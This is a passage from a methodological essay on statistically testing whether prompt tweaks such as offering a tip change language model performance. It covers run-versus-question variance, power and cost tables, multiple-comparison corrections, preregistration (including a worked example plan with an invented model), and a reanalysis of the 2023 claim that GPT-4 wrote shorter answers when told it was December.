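The first runs reduce the error a lot, and later ones reduce it less and less. Unlimited runs would measure the tip's effect on these 200 questions exactly, but an error of s/√Q would remain because the questions are only a sample. Only more questions can reduce that error. If the tester cares only about these 200 questions, the s² term drops out and enough runs can make the error as small as the tester likes, but claims about tipping are rarely that narrow.

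These numbers depend on v and s, and the assumed v of 0.12 is fairly cautious. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and found values of v between 0.011 and 0.087. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80 percent of the problems. They used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and v would probably be larger at higher temperatures. With v = 0.05, one run per question on 200 questions would detect an effect of 6.3 points instead of 9.7.

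The value of s is harder to guess. The average change of 4.9 points that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on individual GPQA Diamond questions suggests an s of about 6 points. Rewording the question can have much more varied effects, especially on small models. Faghih and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common mistakes. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time, and two answers to different wordings of the same question differed 17.2 percent of the time. The first figure is 2v, and the second is 2v plus the average squared difference between the success rates under the two wordings. That average squared difference is therefore 0.106, which implies an s of about 33 points.

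With an s that large, the standard error on 200 questions could not fall below 2.3 points, however many runs the tester did. In Chen and colleagues' results for individual tasks, subtracting the variance between reruns from the variance between wordings gives an s of about 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. A tester using a small model, or comparing very different prompts, should not assume that s is 5 points.

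### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

Suppose a model answers 200 questions 25 times each and gets 60 percent of the 5,000 answers right. If v is 0.12, the standard error for its accuracy on questions of this kind is 2.5 points, about what 385 independent answers would give. The usual formula for 5,000 independent answers gives 0.7 points, which is too low because answers to the same question tend to agree. If the model always gets a question right, for example, its 25th correct answer adds nothing to what the first one showed.

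*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the example of AIME25, a 30-question mathematics benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs ten times per model. If all ten runs gave identical answers, treating them as independent would mean counting 300 observations instead of 30, and the p-values would be far too small.

Zhou and colleagues measured how treating all runs as independent affects confidence intervals on their 99 programming problems. The intervals are about half as wide as they should be for predicting scores on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for measuring performance on those 99 problems alone. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 16 were indistinguishable.

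For a difference between two prompts, counting every answer as independent can also make the standard error too large or too small. In the example with 25 runs per question, it gives a standard error of 1.0 points when the correct figure is 0.8. If the tip's effect varied by 20 points between questions instead of 5, the correct figure would be 1.6. The tester can calculate the standard error without estimating v or s. For each question, they subtract the share correct without the tip from the share correct with it, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200.

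Sometimes even the questions are not independent, for example when several are about the same passage or are translations of one another. The tester should then treat each group of related questions as one unit. When Miller made this correction for a reading-comprehension benchmark with 588 groups, the standard error roughly tripled. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise recommends planning the size of a study around the number of independent units rather than the number of answers.

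Researchers seem to disagree about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval around a typical model's score by only 14 percent. Wang finds that averaging over runs can make a test several times more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a typical comparison of two models needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance with one run per question, but only 2 to 4 points with many runs.

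Both can be right because one concerns a single score and the other a paired comparison. The uncertainty in a single score comes mostly from the difficulty of the questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. A paired comparison removes most of that uncertainty, leaving mainly variation between runs. A test of a tip is a paired comparison of a model with itself, so Wang's result applies, and repeated runs are worthwhile until 2v/R is small compared with s².

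Asking one question 500 times with a tip and 500 times without it is a much worse use of 1,000 answers. This design can measure the tip's effect on that question fairly precisely. As an estimate of the tip's effect on other questions, though, the result has a standard error of at least s, and a single question gives no information about the size of s. The 477-run test behind the December claim has this limitation.

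Repeating one prompt misses the variation between wordings, so it makes a model look more dependable than it is for people who phrase things in their own way. Schwager and colleagues found that equivalent versions of a prompt changed small models' answers to personality questions by between half a step and a full step on a five-point scale. Faghih and colleagues compared five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. In 11 of 12 settings, the model was significantly less likely to get all five right when the wordings differed, by up to 11.3 percentage points.

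### From the smallest effect that matters to a budget

The smallest effect that matters depends on how the result will be used. Suppose a company has a model write 1,000 programs a month, and a programmer spends 10 minutes on each failure. If a tip raises the pass rate by 3 points, it prevents 30 failures and saves five hours a month. A gain of half a point saves 50 minutes, which might be less than the time it takes to retest the tip whenever the model changes. For this company, 3 points is a reasonable threshold. A company that generates a million programs a month would care about a much smaller effect.

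The tester should set this threshold before seeing any results, because a threshold chosen afterwards can easily make the result look important or negligible. *JudgeSense* treated differences below 0.02 on its consistency score as too small to matter, but it acknowledges that this number was chosen after seeing the results for the first model. It also reversed its earlier conclusion that there was no effect on judgments of factual accuracy, which was based on three models from one company. When 24 models were tested, only four showed an effect below the threshold.

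Setting the threshold too low is expensive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a test designed to detect a gain too small to act on wastes its budget. Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed to detect an effect of size d with 80 percent power:

R = 2v / [Q(d/2.8)² − s²]

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of runs is enough, and the tester needs more questions. The table uses the same v and s as before and assumes each answer costs 2 cents.

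| Smallest effect that matters | Runs with 200 questions | Answers and cost | Runs with 800 questions | Answers and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 1,600 ($32) | 1 | 1,600 ($32) |
| 3 points | 12 | 4,800 ($96) | 3 | 4,800 ($96) |
| 2 points | 32 | 12,800 ($256) | 7 | 11,200 ($224) |
| 1 point | about 4,700 | 1.9 million ($38,000) | 32 | 51,200 ($1,024) |

For effects of 3 points or more, it makes little difference whether the tester uses many runs on a few questions or a few runs on many. For a 1-point effect, 200 questions are barely enough in principle, and using 800 instead reduces the total number of model calls by about 97 percent. Published studies of small effects need samples in the thousands. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in models' decisions, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points, each measured on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. Even so, the confidence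 intervals were 5.7 points wide on average, and only 35 of the 52 excluded zero.

These costs leave out the work of finding or writing new questions and checking their answers. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget. Adapted to a comparison of two prompts, their rule is

R = √[(v/s²) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer)]

With v = 0.12 and s = 0.05, the best number of runs per question is 12 if a new question costs as much as three answers, and about 49 if it costs as much as 50. The 25 runs that Meincke and colleagues used are sensible for the same v and s if a new question costs as much as 13 answers.

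The tester can replace the assumed values with estimates from a pilot, a small trial with two or three runs per question in each condition. The disagreements between repeated runs give v, and subtracting 2v/R from the variance of the differences for individual questions gives s². Both estimates will be rough, so repeating the calculation with a larger s is worthwhile. If s were 15 points instead of 5, detecting a 3-point effect with 200 questions would take 523 runs instead of 12. Increasing the number of questions to 400 would reduce that to 11.

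A test that can detect a 3-point effect can also provide good evidence that there is no effect that large. If the tip does nothing, an equivalence test needs 13 runs per question instead of 12 to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 3 points in either direction.

Most of the 39 prompts described earlier need only one run per task. They include 12 prompts with a tip and 12 with a matching request, so running each once gives 12 answers per task for each type, enough to detect an average effect of 3 points. The plain prompt, its identical copy and the positive control have no such variants, so each needs 12 runs. The total is 72 answers per task, or 14,400 per model, at a cost of $288.

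This design gives little information about individual wordings. Each wording appears in three positions, which gives three runs per task, enough to detect only differences of 5.7 points or more between a tip and its matching request. Detecting a 3-point difference for each wording separately requires running each of those 36 prompts four times, which raises the total to 36,000 answers per model, or $720.

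## Preregistering the test

A good test of tipping costs a few hundred dollars. For the same money, a tester can try many wordings and publish only the one that worked, even without meaning to mislead anyone. The main defense is to preregister the test by posting the hypothesis, method and planned analysis, before collecting any data, on a site that records the date, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted.

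### How ordinary choices produce false findings

Standard methods can produce evidence for an impossible effect. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) played one of two songs to each of 20 students and then asked for their birth dates. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040).

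The data were real, but the researchers had deliberately left out parts of what they did. They had tested 34 students with three songs and dropped one. They had asked a dozen questions, including how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner, and had checked for significance after about every ten students. They had adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

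They then simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, with 20 people per group, and counted how often a researcher who kept some choices open would find at least one significant result. Each choice has an equivalent in a test of a tip.

| Choice left open | Equivalent in a prompt test | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | Two judges' scores, or their average | 9.5% |
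| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | More runs if the first batch shows nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender or look for a difference by gender | Adjusting for task difficulty, or looking for a difference by difficulty | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | Choosing among tips of $20, $200 and $2,000 | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The exact false positive rates would differ in a prompt test, but the rate should be 5 percent in every row. Repeatedly checking the results raises it further. A researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested for significance after adding one more person to each group, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22 percent of the time. Language model runs have no natural limit like 50, so a tester who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result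 for any useless sentence.

A tester who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that most researchers run one sensible test rather than picking the best of many, but they choose it after seeing the data, and different data would have led them to a different sensible test. Suppose a tip has no effect overall, but the model does better on hard tasks when offered one. The tester tests that difference and explains that a tip encourages effort. If the easy tasks had improved instead, the tester would have tested those and explained that a tip prevents carelessness, so there were several ways to succeed even though only one test was run.

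One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which students appeared to foresee where erotic pictures would show up on a screen, but not other pictures. Bem replied that earlier studies had led him to predict this. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but point out that if the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, that would also have fitted the theory, because arousal could interfere with foresight.

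A p-value counts results that chance could have produced but didn't, so it depends on how the researchers would have analyzed data they did not get. This is why it can be fair to criticize them for analyses they never ran. Writing down the analysis in advance establishes what they would have done with other data.

### Eleven useless wordings

Suppose a tester tries eleven wordings of a tip, none of which has any effect, and compares each with its own control. Each comparison has a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43 percent. The chance of at least one significant improvement is lower, at 24 percent, because some false positives will be declines in performance.

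If the tester compares all eleven wordings with the same plain prompt, the comparisons are not independent. With equal runs per condition, the chance of at least one significant result drops to about 30 percent. But if the plain prompt happens to do badly, all eleven wordings look good at once, and the tester may mistake this for strong confirmation.

The best of the eleven wordings will also look better than it is. If none has a real effect, the largest measured effect will on average be about 1.6 standard errors above zero. With 200 tasks, one run per condition and the earlier value of v = 0.12, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the best wording will seem to add about 5.5 points. With 12 runs per condition, it will seem to add 1.6 points. More runs reduce the exaggeration, but the chance of a false positive stays at 43 percent.

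Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, defines one version of it as the gap between the estimate for the selected treatment and its true average. The simplest remedy is to run the winning wording again, with its control, on new tasks and use only the new result. The winner's curse also matters for published work. For example, EmotionPrompt, a well-known study of emotional appeals, tested eleven sentences and reported results for the best one as well as the average.

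#### Correcting for multiple comparisons

Correcting for multiple tests keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with eleven wordings, each needs a p-value below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. The method works even when the tests are related, but is then stricter than necessary.

The Holm method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the tester stops and treats that one and all the larger ones as not significant.

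Both methods require more answers to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, about 73 percent more at a threshold of 0.0045. A tester who only wants to know whether tipping works can instead average the results over all the wordings and test that average once. This single test needs no correction and uses the runs for every wording.

Rubin (2024), in *Redundant Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that correction suits a claim about the whole family of hypotheses, such as "at least one of these wordings works", but that researchers often apply it unnecessarily when they are making a separate claim about each one. Skipping the correction is reasonable if the tester reports all eleven results and treats each as a separate question. But prompting advice is usually about whichever wording scored highest, and someone who searched eleven wordings for the best one has in effect made a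 claim about the family, so correction is needed.

Simmons and colleagues raise a different objection, that correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many were run. Nobody knows that number when the choices are made informally, but a preregistration fixes it in advance.

### Why cheap experiments make this worse

A tester who tries 59 wordings that have no effect, each with its own control, has a 95 percent chance of at least one significant result. With 200 tasks, one run per condition and 2 cents per answer, all 59 tests cost $472. Fifty-nine experiments the size of Bargh's hallway studies would have taken 1,770 students.

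Wording is only one of many choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far the rest can move a result. The experiment concerned anchoring, the tendency to let a number mentioned earlier influence an estimate. Vaccaro varied six things:

- nine models from three families
- three system prompts
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of mentioning the anchor
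- five estimation questions
- whether to keep or drop outliers.

These combine into 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each version. Zero means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, and some is chance. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models are prone to anchoring. The exercise shows that a list of successes can be weak evidence. A researcher who tested nine models could report only three, from different families, that all showed humanlike anchoring. The result would seem robust, but there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a reader couldn't tell whether the other six disagreed.

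Researchers have similar freedom when they use a model to label data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a text is left-wing, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. This figure probably slightly overstates how easily researchers can invent effects, because a nonsignificant result with human labels does not prove that the effect is zero.

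They also found that honest researchers would often reach wrong conclusions, for about 31 percent of the hypotheses even with the best models. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained differences in risk, so careful prompt writing offers little protection. Results close to the significance threshold were the most likely to be wrong.

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) name the practice after "p-hacking", the older term for adjusting an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05. They also coin "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. Their main advice is to avoid using language models to analyze data, which doesn't help when the model itself is the subject. Their fallback advice, to register the prompts in advance and record every later change, is more useful here.

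### What to write down

Vaccaro offers a preregistration template for experiments on language models. It starts with the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", the temperature and other settings, the maximum answer length, the number of retries, and the date of access. The limits on length and retries matter because a model may do better with longer answers or more retries, so raising a limit for only one condition could create an effect.

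The prompts go in word for word, including the system prompt and any examples, so that the tester can't choose among wordings later.

The template also includes the pilot history, which covers how many wordings and models the tester tried while developing the experiment and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen wordings in a pilot is legitimate, but readers need to know about it, because the registered wording may have done well by chance. Ordinary papers rarely include this information, and it is the part of the template that most directly addresses how easy it is to run many experiments.

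The tester also decides in advance whether to count a refusal as a failure, try again or exclude it, since that choice alone can reverse a result. If another model grades the answers, the plan gives that model's version and instructions and states what happens when it refuses to grade or when two graders disagree.

Finally, the tester separates confirmatory analyses, which test the registered hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which are used to look for new ideas. Each confirmatory analysis has a main outcome, a statistical test and a rule for interpreting the result, all named in advance. Exploratory analyses can be anything, as long as the tester labels them. The plan lists every model and wording to be tested, and the tester reports the results for all of them, because three successes picked from tests of six models are much weaker evidence than a full report on three.

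The plan can also include decisions that depend on early results, as long as testers write down the rule in advance. For example, a tester might commit to using harder tasks if the model passes more than 90 percent of the pilot tasks.

*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe et al., 2026) proposes prompt cards, which are structured summaries of a prompt's purpose, data, examples, construction and known weaknesses. It recommends naming the precise model, because providers release new versions every few months and subtle differences between versions can change the output. A prompt card helps someone else reuse or repeat a prompt, but it describes work already done, so it can't show that the tester chose the analysis before seeing the results.

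### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works in psychology partly because participants have not yet been tested when researchers register a study. A language model is always available, so a tester could run the whole experiment, choose the best version and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop the experiment on current models, register it along with rules for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterward. This prevents researchers from tuning the prompts to that model before they register.

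The study concerns models used as measuring instruments. In one task, models had to decide whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was taken to be zero. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. An unscrupulous researcher would want to find many AI reviews, or that people ate less on the second day.

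They tried 11 configurations, which differed in the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in groups of ten. Some pushed the model toward the desired answer, for example by telling it that the second day might include healthier substitutions. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. Then they checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released.

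| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The first two rows are mostly retrospective. For the third, the team registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and used Grok 4.20, which was released six days later. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one new model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 7 is about 49 to 97 percent.

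The food diary result is weaker than it appears, because chance alone can often produce 53 percent. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31 percent of attempts. Thomas and colleagues state that a result would have to reach 59 percent to be statistically significant, and only 2 of the 44 hacks did. About 24 percent of all their valid food diary results crossed the 53 percent threshold. Configurations that crossed it on one model did so again on the next model 27 percent of the time, which is only slightly more often. Most of these hacks therefore probably succeeded by luck, which would not carry over to a new test.

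The peer review task gives better evidence that some configurations bias models, since 26 percent of hacks carried over, compared with 12 percent of all results that crossed the threshold. The method reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Waiting for a newer model would not be enough without committing to a plan. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, so a researcher without a plan could have searched again for one that worked. The method also appears to reduce sensitivity only a little. When the team built real differences into the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

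#### What a failure on the next model means for a tip

When researchers use a model to read food diaries, the truth about the diaries does not depend on the model. If the result disappears with the next model, at least one measurement was wrong. The effect of a prompt, however, can depend on the model. A tip could really help one model and do nothing for its successor, as the results for different Llama 2 models suggest. A failure to replicate on the next model could therefore mean either that the original finding was false or that it was true only of the old model.

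To tell these apart, the tester needs to repeat the test on the old model too, with tasks that were not used to choose the wording.

| Old model, new tasks | Next model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The tip works on more than one model |
| Effect | No effect | The tip works on the old model only |
| No effect | No effect | The original finding was luck |
| No effect | Effect | Unclear, and worth a third test |

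The tester can report "no effect" only if an equivalence test shows that the effect is too small to matter, because a nonsignificant result could be due to chance. The tester also has to repeat the test on the old model before the provider withdraws it.

### Objections and repairs

The argument for preregistration is that the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and preregistration has to replace that limit. Some researchers doubt that it helps. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

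Horton and colleagues have a point, though, because other people can easily check an inexpensive experiment. Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the test, but a rerun repeats any scoring bug or lucky choice of tasks and does not reveal the versions the tester abandoned. A skeptic has to write new tasks, and few people will do that for every prompting tip they read.

Preregistration may slow exploration, but it still allows it. Many interesting behaviors of language models were found by people playing around, and testers can keep doing this as long as they label what they find as exploratory and confirm it separately. For a prompt test, confirmation may take an afternoon. Waiting for a new model takes longer, but Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days. The wait would be much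 longer for a tester who accepted models from only one company.

A dishonest tester can also run everything first and register afterward. Asking for the pilot history helps mainly with honest people who wouldn't otherwise think to mention it. It also means that a dishonest tester has to write a false statement to hide a pilot. Simmons and colleagues argue, about their own disclosure rules, that people can easily excuse leaving out an inconvenient fact but not writing a false statement. Committing to test a future model gives stronger protection because the tester can't see the results before registering. Someone could still register many plans and mention only the successful one, so AsPredicted flags near-duplicates, and OSF eventually makes registrations public.

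The most practical objection is that plans go wrong. The software used to test a prompt may have bugs that nobody notices until the data arrive. The tester must then either run a broken test or change the plan to fix them and appear to be cheating. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe three such repairs from their own research, in which a language model proposed rules for tasks such as factory scheduling and a program checked them.

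In the scheduling study, the program crashed after 37 pairs of problems because it had generated a problem with no workable schedule. The registered plan already required replacing such problems, but the code replaced only some of them. The researchers fixed the code and kept the 37 pairs. They also published a check, which anyone can rerun, confirming that none of those pairs should have been replaced.

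A trial run exposed a mistake in the plan for a study of payments to workers. Any acceptable rule had to pay each of 20 workers at least 3 units, or at least 60 in total, but the budget was 50. Every rule would have failed, and the researchers might have concluded that language models can't design payment rules. They raised the budget to 100 before collecting data.

The bug in a study of task assignment was the most dangerous because it didn't cause a crash. The scoring code altered the data it was reading, so each rule affected the scores of the rules tested after it, and all the rules received identical scores. The researchers noticed this during a trial run.

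They derive a few rules from these cases. The tester must discard all trial runs, record every change in a dated log without deleting earlier entries, and state how each change affects data already collected. A claim that a change has no effect must come with a check that others can run. The success criteria, thresholds and scoring may not change after data collection begins.

This system is sensible, but the evidence for it is three cases that the researchers audited themselves. They also admit that their rules do not cover how to choose new values, such as the budget of 100, which they set by judgment. For a prompt test, the ban on changing the scoring may be too strict. If the scoring program turns out to reject correct code, the tester can fix the program, rescore the saved answers from every condition and publish both sets of results, so that readers can see whether the fix changed the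 conclusion.

### A completed preregistration

The example below preregisters a test of the claim that offering a tip raises the share of working programs by at least 3 percentage points. The model, provider and pilot results are invented. The plan uses the four tips, matching requests and placebos described earlier, but puts them only at the end of the user's message.

Each type of sentence gets 16 runs per task. If v is 0.12 and s is 5 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the main comparison is 0.9 points. The test then has almost a 90 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect. If the tip does nothing, the test has a similar chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 3 points.

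| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and status | December 4, 2026. The tester has not collected any answers to the 200 registered tasks. |
| Hypothesis | Offering a tip raises the share of programs that pass all their tests by at least 3 percentage points, compared with a similar request that doesn't mention money. |
| Current model | Larch 4, version larch-4-2026-11-16, through the provider's API. |
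| Next model | The first general-purpose model that the maker of Larch releases after this date, excluding small versions and any that cost more than 5 cents per answer. |
| Settings | Temperature 1, a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, no tools. The program retries only after a connection error. |
| Prompts | System prompt: "You are a programming assistant." User's message: the task, then "Put the finished program in one code block.", then one added sentence. An attached file contains all 12 sentences word for word. |
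| Other conditions | The plain prompt, an identical copy of it, and a positive control that adds an example input and its correct output. |
| Pilot history | Five tips on 20 other tasks, with Larch 4 only. The tester dropped "I'll tip you if this runs" because the model twice asked how the payment would work. The other four raised the pass rate by an average of 2 points, which could easily be chance. |
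| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, in an attached file. Each of the 12 sentences runs 4 times per task, and each of the other three conditions runs 16 times. This makes 19,200 answers per model, or $384 at 2 cents each, in random order. The tester will not stop early or add runs. |
| Scoring | A program passes if it passes every test for its task. Refusals, unfinished answers and missing programs count as failures. The scoring code is attached. |
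| Exclusions | If a task's own reference solution fails its tests, the task drops out of every condition. If more than 20 percent of answers to the plain prompt contain no program, the tester moves to the next eligible model and reports having done so. |
| Main analysis | For each task, subtract the pass rate with the four requests from the pass rate with the four tips. Average the differences over all tasks. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. |
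| Decision rule | If the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −3 and 3 points, any effect is too small to matter. Otherwise, if the 95 percent interval lies above zero, the tip helps, and if it lies below zero, the tip does harm. Any other result is inconclusive. |
| Secondary analysis | Each tip against its own matching request, with the Holm correction for four tests. |
| Exploratory analysis | Answer length, format, refusals, the placebos, and any difference between easy and hard tasks. |
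| Validity checks | If the plain prompt and its copy differ by more than 3 points, or the positive control does not beat the plain prompt, the tester reports a failed test and draws no conclusion about tips. |
| Repairs | A dated log lists every change and its effect on data already collected. The hypothesis and the decision rule will not change. If the scoring code needs fixing, the tester publishes results from both versions. |
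| Publication | Results for both models, whatever they are, with every answer and all the code, by March 31, 2027. If no eligible model has appeared by then, the tester publishes the results for Larch 4 alone. |

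## Judging the size of an effect: the date in the prompt

Few people who test a prompt register a plan first, so readers often have to judge a result from whatever numbers the tester posted. In December 2023, Rob Lynch posted two averages, a sample size and a p-value as evidence that a model writes less when its prompt gives the month as December. Readers can use those numbers to work out the size of the effect and how many runs they would need to check it.

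### The winter break hypothesis

The complaints about GPT-4's laziness began in November 2023. The model left out code and sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. On December 8 OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in a post that Science Times (2023) reproduced. The company wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". CIO Dive also quotes OpenAI as saying that training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behavior.

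If the model had not changed since November 11, the date might have made it lazy. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May. OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve the date. The complaints began soon after the company released a new version, and a change in the model would explain that timing at least as well as the date would.

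Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo with a single request, to write code for a machine learning task without using libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and the other as December. Willison quotes the results. Lynch collected 477 answers for each month, with average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. The lengths are in characters, according to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*

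### From a p-value to an effect size

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error to get t. If a tester reports the p-value and the number of runs, a reader can work backward to t, here taking 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ as the p-value itself.

1. With 477 answers per month, this p-value corresponds to a t of about 5.2.
2. Cohen's d equals t × √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per condition. That gives 5.2 × √(2/477), or about 0.34.
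3. The difference between the averages is 212 characters. Dividing it by d gives the standard deviation of the individual answers, about 630 characters.
4. Dividing the difference by t gives its standard error, about 41 characters. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 130 to 290 characters.

December answers were 4.9 percent shorter than May answers, with an interval from about 3 to 7 percent. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the month made no difference. The p-value is tiny largely because there were so many runs. With 50 runs per month, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.09.

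Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". It was small, but random sampling almost never produces a t of 5.2. The two system prompts probably did produce different average lengths for this request. Any two system prompts can do that, though, so the reason may have nothing to do with December. To show that December is special, Lynch would have needed to test the other ten months too. Even then, if only the wording mattered, December would have been the shortest of the twelve about one time in 12.

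Lynch also tested only one request, which has the limits described earlier, and he did not measure quality. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability from its behavior, since a model that can do something may not do it for a particular prompt. Shorter answers are a change in behavior, and they may contain equally good code. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* correctly reported that answers were 5 percent shorter, but TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* called the model about 5 percent less productive.

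Even if the effect were real and general, it would not explain the complaints, which were about refusals and code the model left for users to finish. A user is unlikely to notice that an answer of more than 4,000 characters is 212 characters shorter, a difference of perhaps half a dozen lines of code.

### Arawjo's attempts to repeat the test

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and could not. His December 12 post, which Science Times reprinted, begins "Still can't reproduce at N=240" and ends by saying that ChatGPT has no "seasonal affective disorder". He did not specify whether the 240 answers were per month or in total.

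Ximalaya Technology Team describes a smaller attempt, with 80 answers for each month and a p-value of about 0.089. It doesn't name the tester, but this was probably Arawjo's first try, since the tester used ChainForge, a program Arawjo created for comparing prompts.

These attempts are evidence against the effect Lynch reported only to the extent that they were likely to detect it. A test needs about 140 answers for each month to have 80 percent power at d = 0.34, by the method used earlier for choosing the number of runs.

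| Answers per month | Chance of a significant result if d is 0.34 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 56% |
| 120 (if N=240 was the total) | 74% |
| 140 | 80% |
| 240 (if N=240 was per month) | 96% |

The first attempt had little better than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as Lynch's. Its p-value implies a d of about 0.27, close to Lynch's 0.34. If the December answers were the shorter ones, which the summary does not specify, this supposed failure found nearly the same effect with fewer runs. The N=240 attempt would be fairly strong evidence against an effect as large as Lynch's if it had 240 answers per month, but not if it had 120.

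Arawjo also objected to Lynch's statistics. He found that answer lengths were not normally distributed and concluded that a t-test could not compare them. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo then used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. The objection is weak for a sample this large, because a t-test compares averages, and the average of 477 answers is close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are quite skewed. Changing the test also does not solve the problem of low power.

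According to Ximalaya Technology Team, the original test cost about $28, or roughly 3 cents per answer, so a proper check with 140 answers per month would have cost less than $9.

### Equivalence tests

Arawjo wanted to show that December makes no difference, and a nonsignificant result can't show that. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than the smallest effect that matters, which the tester has to choose beforehand.

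Suppose the tester decides that a difference in length of less than 125 characters, about 3 percent or d = 0.2, would not matter. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests: one checks whether the data rule out an effect of +0.2 or more, and the other whether they rule out an effect of −0.2 or less. If both succeed at the 0.05 level, the tester can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error on one side.

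The table applies this margin to the two December tests and to two invented ones. The second row assumes that the December answers were shorter.

| Test | Answers per month | Measured d | p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch | 477 | 0.34 | < 0.001 | 0.23 to 0.44 | Larger than the margin |
| ChainForge attempt | 80 | 0.27 | 0.089 | 0.01 to 0.53 | Inconclusive |
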